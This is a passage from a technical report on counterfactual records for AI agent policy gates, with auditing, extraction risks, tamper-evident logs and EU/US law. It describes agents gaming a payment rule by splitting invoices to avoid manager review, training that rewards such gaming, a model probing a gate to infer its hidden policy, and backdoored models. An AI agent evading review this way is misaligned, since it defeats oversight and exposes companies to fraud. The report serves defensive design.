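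The company also shouldn't know which records the auditor will check. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. They also calculate that if an auditor sends 400 questions, split equally between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of unfairness by falsifying two answers.

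Their remedy is to make the provider answer a much larger set of questions and use cryptography to let the auditor retrieve some of the answers without the provider learning which. The provider then has to falsify many more answers to hide the same unfairness. They designed this for fairness audits, but a log of counterfactual records offers similar protection without the cryptography, because the company writes all the records before the auditor picks a sample. This works only if nobody can alter the log in between.

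### What remains with a learned gate

A learned model usually has too many possible inputs to check them all, but for some neural networks a solver can still find the nearest counterfactual. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes a search that gradually extends to greater distances. If the solver proves that no counterfactual exists within a distance of 1.0 and then finds one at 1.1, the margin must lie between those two values, however the owner trained the model. *VeriX* (2022) uses a similar solver to find the facts that explain a decision and a counterfactual for each one. The underlying problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, which makes this approach impractical for language models.

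Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system of commitments can't stop a company from training a model to give innocent-looking explanations and then committing to that model. Preventing this would require a proof of how the company trained the model, which their system doesn't include.

A company can also train several models honestly and choose the one with the most convenient explanations. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, tested this on 23 datasets. For each dataset, they identified the most important fact in a standard model, then had software search for an hour for more accurate models in which that fact was no longer among the three most important. They found none for about a third of the datasets, but for roughly another third, almost every more accurate model met this condition.

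The software had not been searching for these explanations. When Sharma and colleagues made it do so, it found a suitable model in an average of six minutes on the datasets where this was possible. They measured the importance of facts rather than counterfactuals, but two models that rely on different facts will often also differ in which changes would reverse a decision.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues propose a measure of this risk in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026). They take all the models whose accuracy is close to the best and identify which fact is important in the most models. The score is one minus the share of models in which that fact is important. A score of 0.6 means that even this fact is important in only 40% of the models. Across 28 datasets, one popular automated tool, H2O, produced much less consistent explanations than another, AutoGluon. An auditor could ask for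 this score before the company chooses its gate, because the rejected models may no longer exist afterwards.

Full access to a model may not be enough either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training certain kinds of model can hide a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with the weights and training data.

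If the gate is a language model, the company can also exploit verdicts that vary between runs. Suppose the gate permits a changed request 30% of the time. A company that reruns it up to ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one permit, and could then record that the change "would have been permitted". The rule should fix the number of runs in advance and require the company to report all of them.

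### When the operator also writes the policy

A complete and honest list of changes describes the current policy, which the operator often writes. If the operator raises its approval limit from €4,000 to €40,000, the margin on the €3,900 payment rises from about €100 to about €36,100. Every permitted payment looks less like a close call, although the payments are no safer. *Accountable Algorithms* recommends recording a policy before anyone knows whom it will affect. This stops an operator from writing a rule for one vendor, but not from making the whole policy lenient.

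The operator also decides what counts as a fact. Suppose a gate denies payments above €4,000 to unverified vendors. Either lowering the amount or verifying the vendor would reverse a denial, and each changes one fact. The operator then replaces "vendor verified" with three separate facts: identity checked, bank details checked and sanctions list checked. The gate's verdicts stay the same, but verifying a vendor that has passed none of the checks now takes three changes. A rule that selects the fewest changes will therefore always select the amount for such a vendor. A full list of minimal changes would still include the vendor checks.

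Even a full list will omit an awkward fact if the gate never receives it. The company could calculate a "vendor risk tier" elsewhere, based mainly on the vendor's country, and give the gate only the tier. Every counterfactual would then mention the tier instead of the country. Barocas and colleagues observe that explanations of this kind always highlight some facts and leave out others. Here the company has decided what to leave out before the search for counterfactuals begins.

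To detect these choices, an auditor has to trace each fact to its source and compare the policy with the law, contract or internal standard it is supposed to implement. Replaying stored requests under a stricter policy would also show which permits depended on a generous limit. Re-running the gate unchanged can't reveal the choices, because the gate is working as the company designed it.

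## Can an agent use the recorded change to defeat the rule's purpose?

Suppose procurement has verified the vendor, so the €4,200 payment lacks only a manager's approval. The record lists two changes that would reverse the denial: a manager approves, or the amount falls to €4,000. If the agent asks a manager, someone reviews the payment before the money leaves, which is the purpose of the rule. If the agent instead sends two payments of €2,100, both comply with the rule's wording, so the gate permits them and the vendor receives €4,200 without anyone reviewing it.

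The record is accurate, and a re-run check would confirm it. The agent doesn't need to intend harm. It has an invoice to settle, and the record contains the number it needs to decide how large each payment should be. Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as a gap between facts and actions, because a decision maker who names a fact to change usually has one way of changing it in mind, but there are often others.

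### Gaming as a best response

Researchers study this problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The paper models the situation as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule f, which returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant starts with facts x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing the y that maximises

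*f(y) − c(x, y).*

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant moves only if the lowest-cost acceptable y costs less than 2. This y is a counterfactual whose distance is the requester's own cost. A record that uses a similar distance therefore gives the requester its best move without a search.

Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original facts, so it has to allow for how they will react to the rule. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, a book costs €10 and a place is worth €500 to a family. A limit of 100 would admit families who started with little more than 50, because they would buy the rest. If the school requires 150, only families who started with more than 100 will find it worth buying the rest. But families the school wanted must then spend up to €490 on books they don't need.

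Lowering the limit doesn't stop an agent from splitting payments, because an extra tool call takes it very little effort. If the limit were €2,000, the agent could make three payments of €1,400. A better defence is to apply the limit to the total paid against an invoice, or to one vendor over 30 days, instead of to each payment. Two payments of €2,100 would then count as €4,200.

### When a change leaves the risk untouched

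Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming and improvement by their effects. A response to a rule is an improvement if it causes a better value of whatever the decision maker cares about, and gaming if it changes only the decision. To adapt this to a gate, let L be the loss that the rule exists to prevent, and let a be an action that changes the facts from x to x′. The action games the rule if

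*D(x) = deny, D(x′) = permit, and E[L | x, do(a)] ≥ E[L | x].*

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected loss if the original payment had gone ahead. The left-hand side is the expected loss after the agent has taken the action and the gate has permitted the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the €4,200 invoice is fraudulent.

| Agent's action | Verdict | Expected loss if the money goes out |
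|---|---|---|
| None | Deny | €210 |
| Splits the payment in two | Permit | €210 |
| Gets approval from a manager who catches four frauds in five | Permit | €42 |
| Gets approval from a manager who approves everything | Permit | €210 |

Neither the gate nor a re-run check can distinguish the last two actions, because both change the same fact to the same value. Whether a change is gaming depends on how the fact came to change.

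Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a mere symptom of the outcome can still produce improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom involves changing its cause. Checking only whether a rule uses facts that cause the outcome can therefore mislead. The "vendor verified" field, for example, doesn't make a vendor honest. But if the field can be set only by having procurement carry out its checks, an agent that needs it changed will trigger real checks. An agent that can edit the vendor database can change the field without them. Controlling who can edit each recorded fact therefore matters as much as the rule itself.

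They also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which facts cause which. A log of requests and verdicts does not contain that information.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, measured how often ordinary counterfactuals lead to gaming. Using four synthetic or partly synthetic datasets, they simulated people who followed the counterfactuals' advice. In one dataset, an employer predicts applicants' programming skill from their degrees, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The counterfactuals recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits, and the applicants who followed them were accepted but no better qualified. On all three datasets where gaming was easy, improvement rates were close to zero.

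Their alternative recommends only changes to the causes of the outcome. It reliably led to improvement, though people had to do more, such as earn a degree. It also requires a causal model, which the experiments assumed was correct. A company that writes its own payment rules has an easier task because it knows why each rule exists and can mark by hand which changes serve that purpose.

König and colleagues don't want these selective recommendations to replace ordinary counterfactuals everywhere. Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation of what the model actually did, including any reliance on facts it should have ignored. An auditor needs this too, so the change to €4,000 belongs in the auditor's record even if nobody should recommend it.

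### Checking as a price on gaming

Some workarounds will remain however carefully a company defines its facts. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, treat audits as a way to make them more expensive. In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate their income at a cost of 0.3 or misreport their assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than being accepted, so the price of faking a fact is

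*cost of faking + probability of detection × 2.*

| Detection rate | Earn the credential | Inflate income | Misreport assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The applicant misreports assets when the audit rate is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%. A rate of 20% is just enough to remove the advantage of faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best rate is the lowest one that deters gaming, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. Rare checks with severe penalties deter as well as frequent checks with mild ones, but they do more harm to anyone wrongly accused.

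The model fits AI agents less well than loan applicants. It assumes that applicants know the detection rate and weigh the penalty against the gain, whereas an agent pays no fine. Reversing the payments would at least remove the benefit of splitting them, and the people who run the agent might change its instructions if they bore the cost. Still, a rule that adds up payments doesn't depend on the agent caring about penalties, so it is the safer defence where available.

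### What a counterfactual gives away

A denial at €4,200 shows only that the limit is below that amount. One counterfactual reveals the limit, whereas an agent that halved the range with each test would need up to 13 verdicts to find it to the nearest euro.

With more facts, the difference can be larger. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add up weighted facts and compare the total with a threshold. It proves that a single exact counterfactual can reveal the whole model if it minimises straight-line distance from the original request. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction gives the weights and its end point gives the threshold. For example, if a request has the values (1, 1) and its nearest counterfactual is (2, 3), the boundary must be x + 2y = 8.

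The result depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual often alters only one fact and reveals less about the others. Otto and colleagues show that, for n facts, n + 1 counterfactuals are then enough to recover the model. These results assume that facts can take any numerical value, which is not true of approvals or vendor status. But gates with written rules are exposed too. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that optimal counterfactuals can be used to efficiently copy decision trees, which resemble written rules more closely.

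Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied neural networks trained on data about income, reoffending and credit default. With 250 queries, each answered with a verdict and a counterfactual, their copies agreed with the originals in about 90% of cases or more. Copies trained on verdicts alone agreed less often, despite using between 1,192 and 8,059 queries. Receiving several counterfactuals per query made the copies more accurate, so a diverse set makes copying easier when outsiders can read it. Aïvodji and colleagues add that monitoring for suspicious queries is a weak defence when so few are needed.

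This matters little if the agent already has the policy in its instructions, but it does matter if the policy contains limits that the company wants to keep confidential, as fraud rules often do, or if the gate is a learned model. Even then, Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

#### Defences

One defence is to add random noise to the program that generates the counterfactuals. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, tested this on a model that classifies houses as above or below the median price. For a copy built from 1,000 queries, the highest noise level reduced agreement with the model from 80% to 72%. Guessing would give about 50%. But the noise also made the explanations nearly useless, because the average counterfactual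 raised the model's probability for the desired answer by only 0.06, compared with 0.49 without noise. Many of the noisy counterfactuals probably no longer reversed the decision, so they would fail a re-run check.

*Explanations Leak* (2026) defends against a different risk, that outsiders could find out whether a particular person's data was used in training. It combines noise with active learning, a method of choosing which examples to learn from, but this would not hide a payment limit.

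Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no defence that works against all the attacks. They argue that the right defence depends on how the attacker gets the explanation. Limiting queries, for instance, doesn't protect a stored explanation that someone shares or steals, and switching explanations off doesn't stop an attacker from working them out from verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something similar when it found reasons by querying a gate whose policy it could not see.

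Access to the log is therefore the first thing to control in a counterfactual record. Restricting who can read the entries keeps them exact, while adding noise would make them unreliable for the auditor.

### Who should read the record?

The possible readers are the auditor, the person the agent works for, and the agent itself. They don't all need the same version.

| Reader | Entry for the €4,200 payment |
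|---|---|
| Auditor | Permitted if a manager approves, or if the amount is €4,000 |
| Person the agent works for | Needs a manager's approval because of its amount |
| Agent | Ask a manager to approve this payment |

Giving the record only to the auditor reveals the least, but a requester who was denied for several reasons may then keep failing. Arunkumar V argues that how much to disclose depends on the setting. Listing every reason for an access-control denial can help an adversary probe the policy, but a family applying for benefits loses time and money with each failed attempt. Explanations of benefit decisions should therefore list every reason, or at least indicate that more than one applies.

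An agent can retry in seconds, so repeated failure sets it back less than it would a family. But each retry reveals something about the policy, and a task that never finishes hurts the company. Telling the agent nothing would also give up feedback like the LEANGUARD gate's, which helped agents correct more of their blocked actions.

Access-control researchers have long worked on this compromise. Kapadia and colleagues (2004) designed a system that tells denied users how they could get access, while a second policy limits how much of the access policy it may reveal. A payment gate could similarly disclose that approval is needed but withhold the limit. It must not withhold too much, however, since Chowdary and Sural's search rarely found a usable change once they had hidden most of a policy's attribute values.

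Treating the amount as a goal fact, which the search may not change, would also remove the €4,000 option from the agent's version. This is not enough on its own, because the agent could still split the invoice into two payments if it learned the limit elsewhere. The person the agent works for can be trusted with more detail, since a manager can hold an employee responsible for splitting a payment. But that person may also have the strongest motive to avoid the approval, so the rule itself has to catch split payments regardless of who reads the record.

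### If the records become training data

A company might retrain a learned gate on requests that agents made after reading its records. Suppose that, before anyone knew the limit, 3% of 100 large payments and 1% of 900 small ones were fraudulent. Agents then split every large payment in two. The new training data contains no large payments and 1,100 small ones, of which 15, or 1.4%, are fraudulent. The amount no longer helps the gate identify the riskier invoices, although the invoices are the same. If the company lowers the limit in response, agents can split the payments further.

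Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this cycle for credit scores, which applicants might raise by opening dummy credit card accounts. They look for a stable model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on the behaviour it has caused. On partly synthetic loan data, full retraining quickly reached a stable model when applicants responded weakly to advice, but did not reach one when they responded strongly. On Taiwanese credit data, it reached one within a few rounds at every response strength tested. The more strongly applicants responded, the more the lender gained by allowing for their response in advance.

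Avasarala and colleagues assume that the lender knows how facts about an applicant affect one another and the applicant's true creditworthiness. The same knowledge would help an organisation decide which past requests show genuine improvement before it retrains a gate on them.

Training the agent on the records could also teach it to split payments. If it earns a reward whenever the gate permits a payment and the invoice gets settled, splitting the payment earns as much as asking a manager and takes less time. Training would then tend to favour the split, just as Contestant chooses the easiest acceptable change. This is a prediction from the game, not an experimental result, but it suggests basing the reward on whether the agent met the rule's purpose. The agent would then earn nothing for settling the €4,200 invoice without approval, however many payments it used.

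If a company keeps the full record for its auditor but later adds the log to an agent's training data, the agent may still learn the limits that the company withheld from it. The restrictions on who may read the log should therefore also cover its use in training.

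## What must the record contain, and what does the law ask for?

An auditor who receives only a verdict and a list of changes that would have reversed it has to trust whoever compiled the list. To check the list, the auditor also needs the facts given to the gate, the exact version of the gate and the rules used to search for those changes. The main EU and US rules on automated decisions don't require anyone to keep such a record. However, the EU's highest court has said that a kind of counterfactual may be enough to explain an automated decision to the person it affects.

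### A complete entry

A full entry for the refused €4,200 payment might read:

```
entry            48213
decided at       2026-11-16 09:42:07 UTC
requested by     purchasing agent, for accounts payable
request          pay EUR 4,200 to vendor V, invoice 1182
facts            amount: EUR 4,200      (request)
                 vendor verified: no    (vendor list, 13 Nov)
                 manager approval: no   (approvals system)
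gate             payments-7, hash 51d0...a92c
verdict          deny, enforced by the gate

searched at      2026-11-16 09:42:08 UTC
looking for      permit
free to vary     amount, vendor verified, manager approval
held fixed       payee, invoice, requester
distance         number of facts changed
tie-break        vendor, then approval, then amount
changes          (a) vendor verified: yes; manager approval: yes
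                 (b) vendor verified: yes; amount: EUR 4,000 or less
re-run           (a) permit; (b) permit at EUR 4,000
search           exhaustive, 8 of 8 combinations
advice           (a), while payments-7 is in force

previous entry   hash 9c41...e07b
```

The facts in the record are the values the gate received, whether or not they were correct, along with the source of each. If procurement verified the vendor on 14 November, the auditor can see from the source that the gate used an older list.

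The gate line includes a hash, a short string that a program computes from the text of the rules and that changes if the text does. Without it, someone could edit the rules under the same name, "payments-7", and the record would not show the change. *DEMM-Bench* treats the policy behind an agent's decision as a combination of the model version, the prompt template, the available tools, the approval policy and the software release. If the gate is built on a language model, a change to any of these could change its verdict, so the line also needs a version for each, along with the sampling settings and the number of runs.

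The lists of free and fixed facts let a reader distinguish a change that the search was not allowed to try from one that would not have worked. This entry contains every minimal change, so the distance and the tie-break only set the order of the changes.

The "search" line shows whether the program established that no other change exists or just stopped looking. Here the amount is reduced to two ranges, up to €4,000 and above it, so the three facts have eight combinations, and the program tried them all. For a learned model, the line would instead give the number of search steps, the random seed and, if a solver had ruled out any change within a certain distance, that distance.

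The verdict and the search have separate timestamps because the search can run later. In the draft on signed decision records, B requires each record to state whether it was signed at the time of the decision or when someone retrieved it, since a late signature shows only what the log contained then. The draft also requires the record to state whether the component that decides also enforces the decision. If the gate only advises, a "deny" verdict doesn't show whether the payment went out.

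*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about AI decisions, separates these events further, with separate records for the decision, the instruction that followed, the action and its observed effect. The counterfactual belongs in the decision record. For permitted actions, an auditor should also compare the hash of the authorised action with the hash of the executed one, because a €100 margin on an authorised payment of €3,900 means little if the bank sent €39,000.

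### Making later edits visible

A company might write an honest entry and regret it. Suppose the record of the €3,900 payment shows the €100 margin, and the company deletes that line before an audit. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable by including in each entry the hash of the one before:

*previous hash in entry n = SHA-256(entry n − 1).*

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses this formula. Each system must write the entry in one standard layout before hashing it, because a single extra space would change the hash.

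Deleting the margin changes that entry's hash, so it no longer matches the copy in the next entry. But the company can recompute every later entry in order, which makes the chain consistent again. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in seconds.

The rewriting does change the last hash, known as the head of the chain. An outsider who already holds a copy of the old head can detect the change by comparing it with the new one, but if the company keeps the only copy, it can replace that too. Digital signatures don't solve the problem, because a company that holds the signing key can also sign the new entries.

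Abak therefore reserves the protocol's highest level of assurance for chains with an independent witness. The witness signs a statement containing the chain's identity, the last entry's number and hash, the length of the chain and the time. The length matters because a company could drop its latest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Two signing keys don't prove independence, since one company can hold both. The auditor therefore also has to decide whether to accept the witness as independent.

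The witness's signature protects only the entries made before it. If the witness signs every evening, the company can rewrite that day's entries until then. A busy gate would need a signature every few minutes, which software can handle.

A chain also doesn't prove that the decision came before the action. The company could send a payment and write the permit an hour later. B suggests that the gate create an unpredictable code with each permit and that the payment service refuse any payment without that code, so the payment can't precede the permit. The code must work only once and must expire, or an old permit could cover a new payment.

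The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it. The company can add an entry with a false vendor status to the chain just as it would a correct one, and the false entry will also pass a re-run check.

#### Checking one entry without the rest

To verify an entry in a simple chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and the witnessed head. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) uses a Merkle tree instead. A program hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the company supplies the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final hash, and the other entries stay private.

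Kareem and Çeliktaş use groups of 32 and write that checking one of 10,000 records takes about three hashes. Three is the number of levels in the hash tree, but a standard proof would need about 70 hashes, because recomputing each full group takes its other 31. With groups of two, the proof would need only 14. Either proof is at most a few kilobytes.

### Why advice expires and the record doesn't

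Suppose the company adopts payments-8 on 1 December, and the new policy requires two managers to approve any payment above €4,000. An agent that follows the November advice, with a verified vendor and one manager's approval, would be denied again. If the new policy instead raised the limit to €5,000, the agent would ask for an approval it no longer needed. The entry therefore states which policy its advice is based on.

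The rest of the entry remains true of payments-7, but an auditor can check it only if the company has kept that version of the policy. The hash can show that a copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the policy from it.

Existing formats don't guarantee that a decision can be repeated from its record. Abak acknowledges that an AIREP record can name the basis for a decision without preserving a version of the policy complete enough to re-run. An auditor could then confirm every hash in the log and still be unable to repeat any of the decisions.

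Keeping old versions is easy when the policy is a small file of rules, provided the entry also stores anything the rules looked up, such as the time or the vendor's status. It's harder when the gate is a language model hosted by another company, because that company may withdraw the model, leaving the counts from the original runs as the only evidence. A company with such a gate therefore has a strong reason to run the checks at the time of the decision, while a company with written rules can wait until someone asks.

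### What the record costs

The payment entry takes up a little over a kilobyte. A gate that makes a million decisions a day would produce roughly 200 gigabytes of such entries in six months, which is cheap to store. Long documents that a language-model gate reads would take up more space, but the company can store each document once and refer to it by its hash.

A long list of changes can make a record too large. Sharif's draft recommends at most 64 kilobytes per record and has validators reject anything above 256 kilobytes. Ten independent reasons of two facts each produce 1,024 minimal changes. At 30 bytes per fact, listing those changes takes about 300 kilobytes, while listing the ten reasons takes 600 bytes.

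Searching for counterfactuals takes little computation when the rules are written down. The searches that Chowdary and Sural tested took about two milliseconds at best. Hashing and signing add very little, and Kareem and Çeliktaş's prototype produced 4,120 signed records a second with 32 parallel workers. A language-model gate needs much more computation. Confirming one change with 20 runs before and 20 after takes 40 calls to the model, when the original decision may have needed only one. A company could limit the checks to large payments and a random sample, as long as it can't influence which decisions the sample includes.

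Loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to avoid. To keep personal data out of the log, Sharif stores hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the originals. But nobody can re-run a gate on a hash, so a log that contains only hashes can't support a counterfactual. Plain hashes also protect simple facts badly, because anyone who knows the format can hash every whole amount up to €10,000 and look for a match.

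A better arrangement is to store the encrypted facts separately and put only their hashes in the chain, adding a long random number to each fact before hashing it. The company can then delete a person's data without breaking the chain. Sharif's draft similarly replaces a deleted record's content with a "tombstone". However, nobody can re-run a decision after its data is deleted.

The company would have to delete the reversing changes along with the facts, because a entry such as "Permitted if the customer were not on the fraud list" reveals that the customer is on it.

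### Do existing formats have a field for it?

Most of the proposed formats for agent logs don't. The table compares four of them.

| Format | What it records | Policy version | Counterfactual field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIREP (Abak) | Decision, instruction, action and effect | Names the basis, but needn't preserve it | None, but allows extensions |
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Tool calls, decisions, handovers and errors | Optional identifier | None |
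| Signed decision records (B) | Every permit and denial | Not specified | None |
| Decision-Evidence Packets (Kareem and Çeliktaş) | Credit decisions | Included | Yes, for protected attributes |

Two fields in Sharif's format might look like counterfactuals, but neither records what would have changed a gate's verdict. One counts the alternatives the agent considered, without listing them. When a person overrides an agent, the other records what the agent would otherwise have done.

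Companies could add the missing field themselves in AIREP's section for extensions. A general checking program would confirm that nobody had altered a counterfactual stored there, but it would mark the content as "not evaluated" unless it had rules for checking counterfactuals, so an auditor would still have to run the gate.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes one combined record for each decision. A central component judges the agent's intended action, and controls on the network, identities, devices and data carry out the judgment. The record links the decision to what each control did. Tallam's introduction describes the record as structured, complete and tamper-evident, with no mention of reversing changes. The central component can also narrow an agent's permissions, modify an action or undo one, so a counterfactual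 record for such a system would have to name the verdict being sought.

The packets that Kareem and Çeliktaş propose do contain a counterfactual, as do the certificates of the VeriWeave Govern gate. But the packets describe how a credit model would have decided if the applicant's protected attributes, such as gender, had been different. This is meant to detect discrimination, so the change in attributes need not be minimal or reverse the decision.

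Their method also shows that a lender could validly sign and chain a wrong result. The lender first publishes a diagram of which facts affect which others, and the system measures how often gender changes a decision through a forbidden route. In a simulation with direct discrimination, the measured rate was 43%. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left the direct link from gender to the decision out of the diagram, the measured rate fell to 1.2%, the same as with no discrimination.

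None of these formats is an established standard. Abak calls AIREP experimental, and the two drafts are individual submissions. Sharif's draft expired in September 2026, and B's expires in February 2027.

#### Whether a log is sufficient evidence

A log can be in the right format and still lack the information needed to answer an auditor's questions. *DEMM-Bench* tests for this with 64 synthetic cases that cover eight kinds of evidence, including traces, ledgers and policy logs. Some cases have parts missing or damaged. The questions concern who acted, under what authority and policy, on what basis, and how well someone could verify the answers.

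Simple tests that only checked for a trace or a valid format wrongly rated the evidence sufficient in 75% of cases. A test that checked for a ledger made the same mistake in 50%. A scorer that checked each property separately never made it, but its average accuracy was only 56%. Avoiding this mistake does not by itself show that the scorer works well, because a scorer that rated every case insufficient would avoid it too. The labels came from the rules that generated the cases, not from human auditors.

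*DEMM-Bench* also surveyed eight kinds of tool for running agents. Only the products that replay authorisation decisions could re-run stored decisions under a changed policy. The paper suggests that the reason is commercial, because customers notice features that block or preview an action, while better evidence becomes valuable only after something goes wrong.

### Legal duties

Some laws give rights to people affected by a decision, and others require the makers or users of AI systems to keep records or submit to audits. The table shows when each law could apply to an agent's tool call.

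| Rule | Whom or what it covers | When it reaches a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to significant, solely automated decisions | When the call makes or carries out such a decision |
| US Regulation B | Applicants refused credit | When the call refuses credit |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | When the agent is part of such a system |
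| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier AI | Not directly |

The €4,200 payment probably falls under none of them if the vendor is a company. The AI Act does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people rather than companies.

#### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

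In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. But the information the agency gave her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court asked how much more the agency had to disclose.

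The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that, for profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

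This is the closest the law comes to asking for a counterfactual. The Court permitted companies to give counterfactuals but didn't require them to do so, to find the smallest change or to store the answer. It did require them to explain the real procedure, and checking a counterfactual by re-running the decision provides good evidence that it meets that requirement. A language model's untested guess about what would have changed the decision doesn't provide such evidence. A complete entry written for an auditor would probably be too long and technical for the person affected, who needs a plain statement drawn from it.

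The judgment also requires a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret to show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access to trade secrets. A company could therefore ask to keep a fraud limit out of an explanation, but the authority or court would decide.

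Article 15 gives people a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. This helps them find factual errors, which a counterfactual doesn't reveal.

These rights apply to a gate when its verdict settles something important for a person. A gate that stops a loan or a benefit payment may qualify, unless a human makes the final decision, but one that blocks an agent from sending a colleague a file is unlikely to.

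In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score, and official guidance suggests listing no more than four reasons. A typical reason is that card balances are too high compared with credit limits. The applicant learns what counted against them, but not how far the balances would have to fall or whether lowering them would be enough. A counterfactual record would contain both answers, but Regulation B doesn't require them.

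Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions about people. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

#### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

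For an agent that screens job applicants, these purposes seem to cover many of its tool calls, including refused ones. But Article 12 prescribes specific contents, such as the period of use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, wrongly presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system. Article 12 does not mention what would have changed a decision.

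*Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (Springlex, 2024) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Six months is too short if auditors visit once a year, because the record's value depends on someone re-running it.

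These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty.

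The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to explain a system the Office supervises, give access to it and retain the documents needed for an investigation. Counterfactual records would give the company something specific to offer in response, but the Act doesn't require them.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. People disagree about whether this requires a record of each action. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara argues that it does for agents, because separate calls to read, export and delete data can each look harmless but together amount to theft. On this view, every consequential action needs a verdict and a recorded reason. Sirkkavaara develops an oversight tool that produces such records, and accepts that the Act prescribes no particular technical design.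 A critic, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Even Sirkkavaara's list of what a log needs does not include a change that would have reversed the decision.

#### Audits of frontier developers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) applies to a different level of oversight, that of the companies that train the most advanced AI models. It requires large ones to have a "frontier AI framework", a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's section on these frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

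The audit covers the framework, not single tool calls such as a refused payment. But the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If the framework relies on a gate to contain the developer's own AI agents, those materials could include the gate's log. The auditor might then want to know how close the permitted actions came to being refused, and the developer could not work that out afterwards unless it had stored the facts and the old versions of its gate.

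## What can an auditor learn that an ordinary log does not show?

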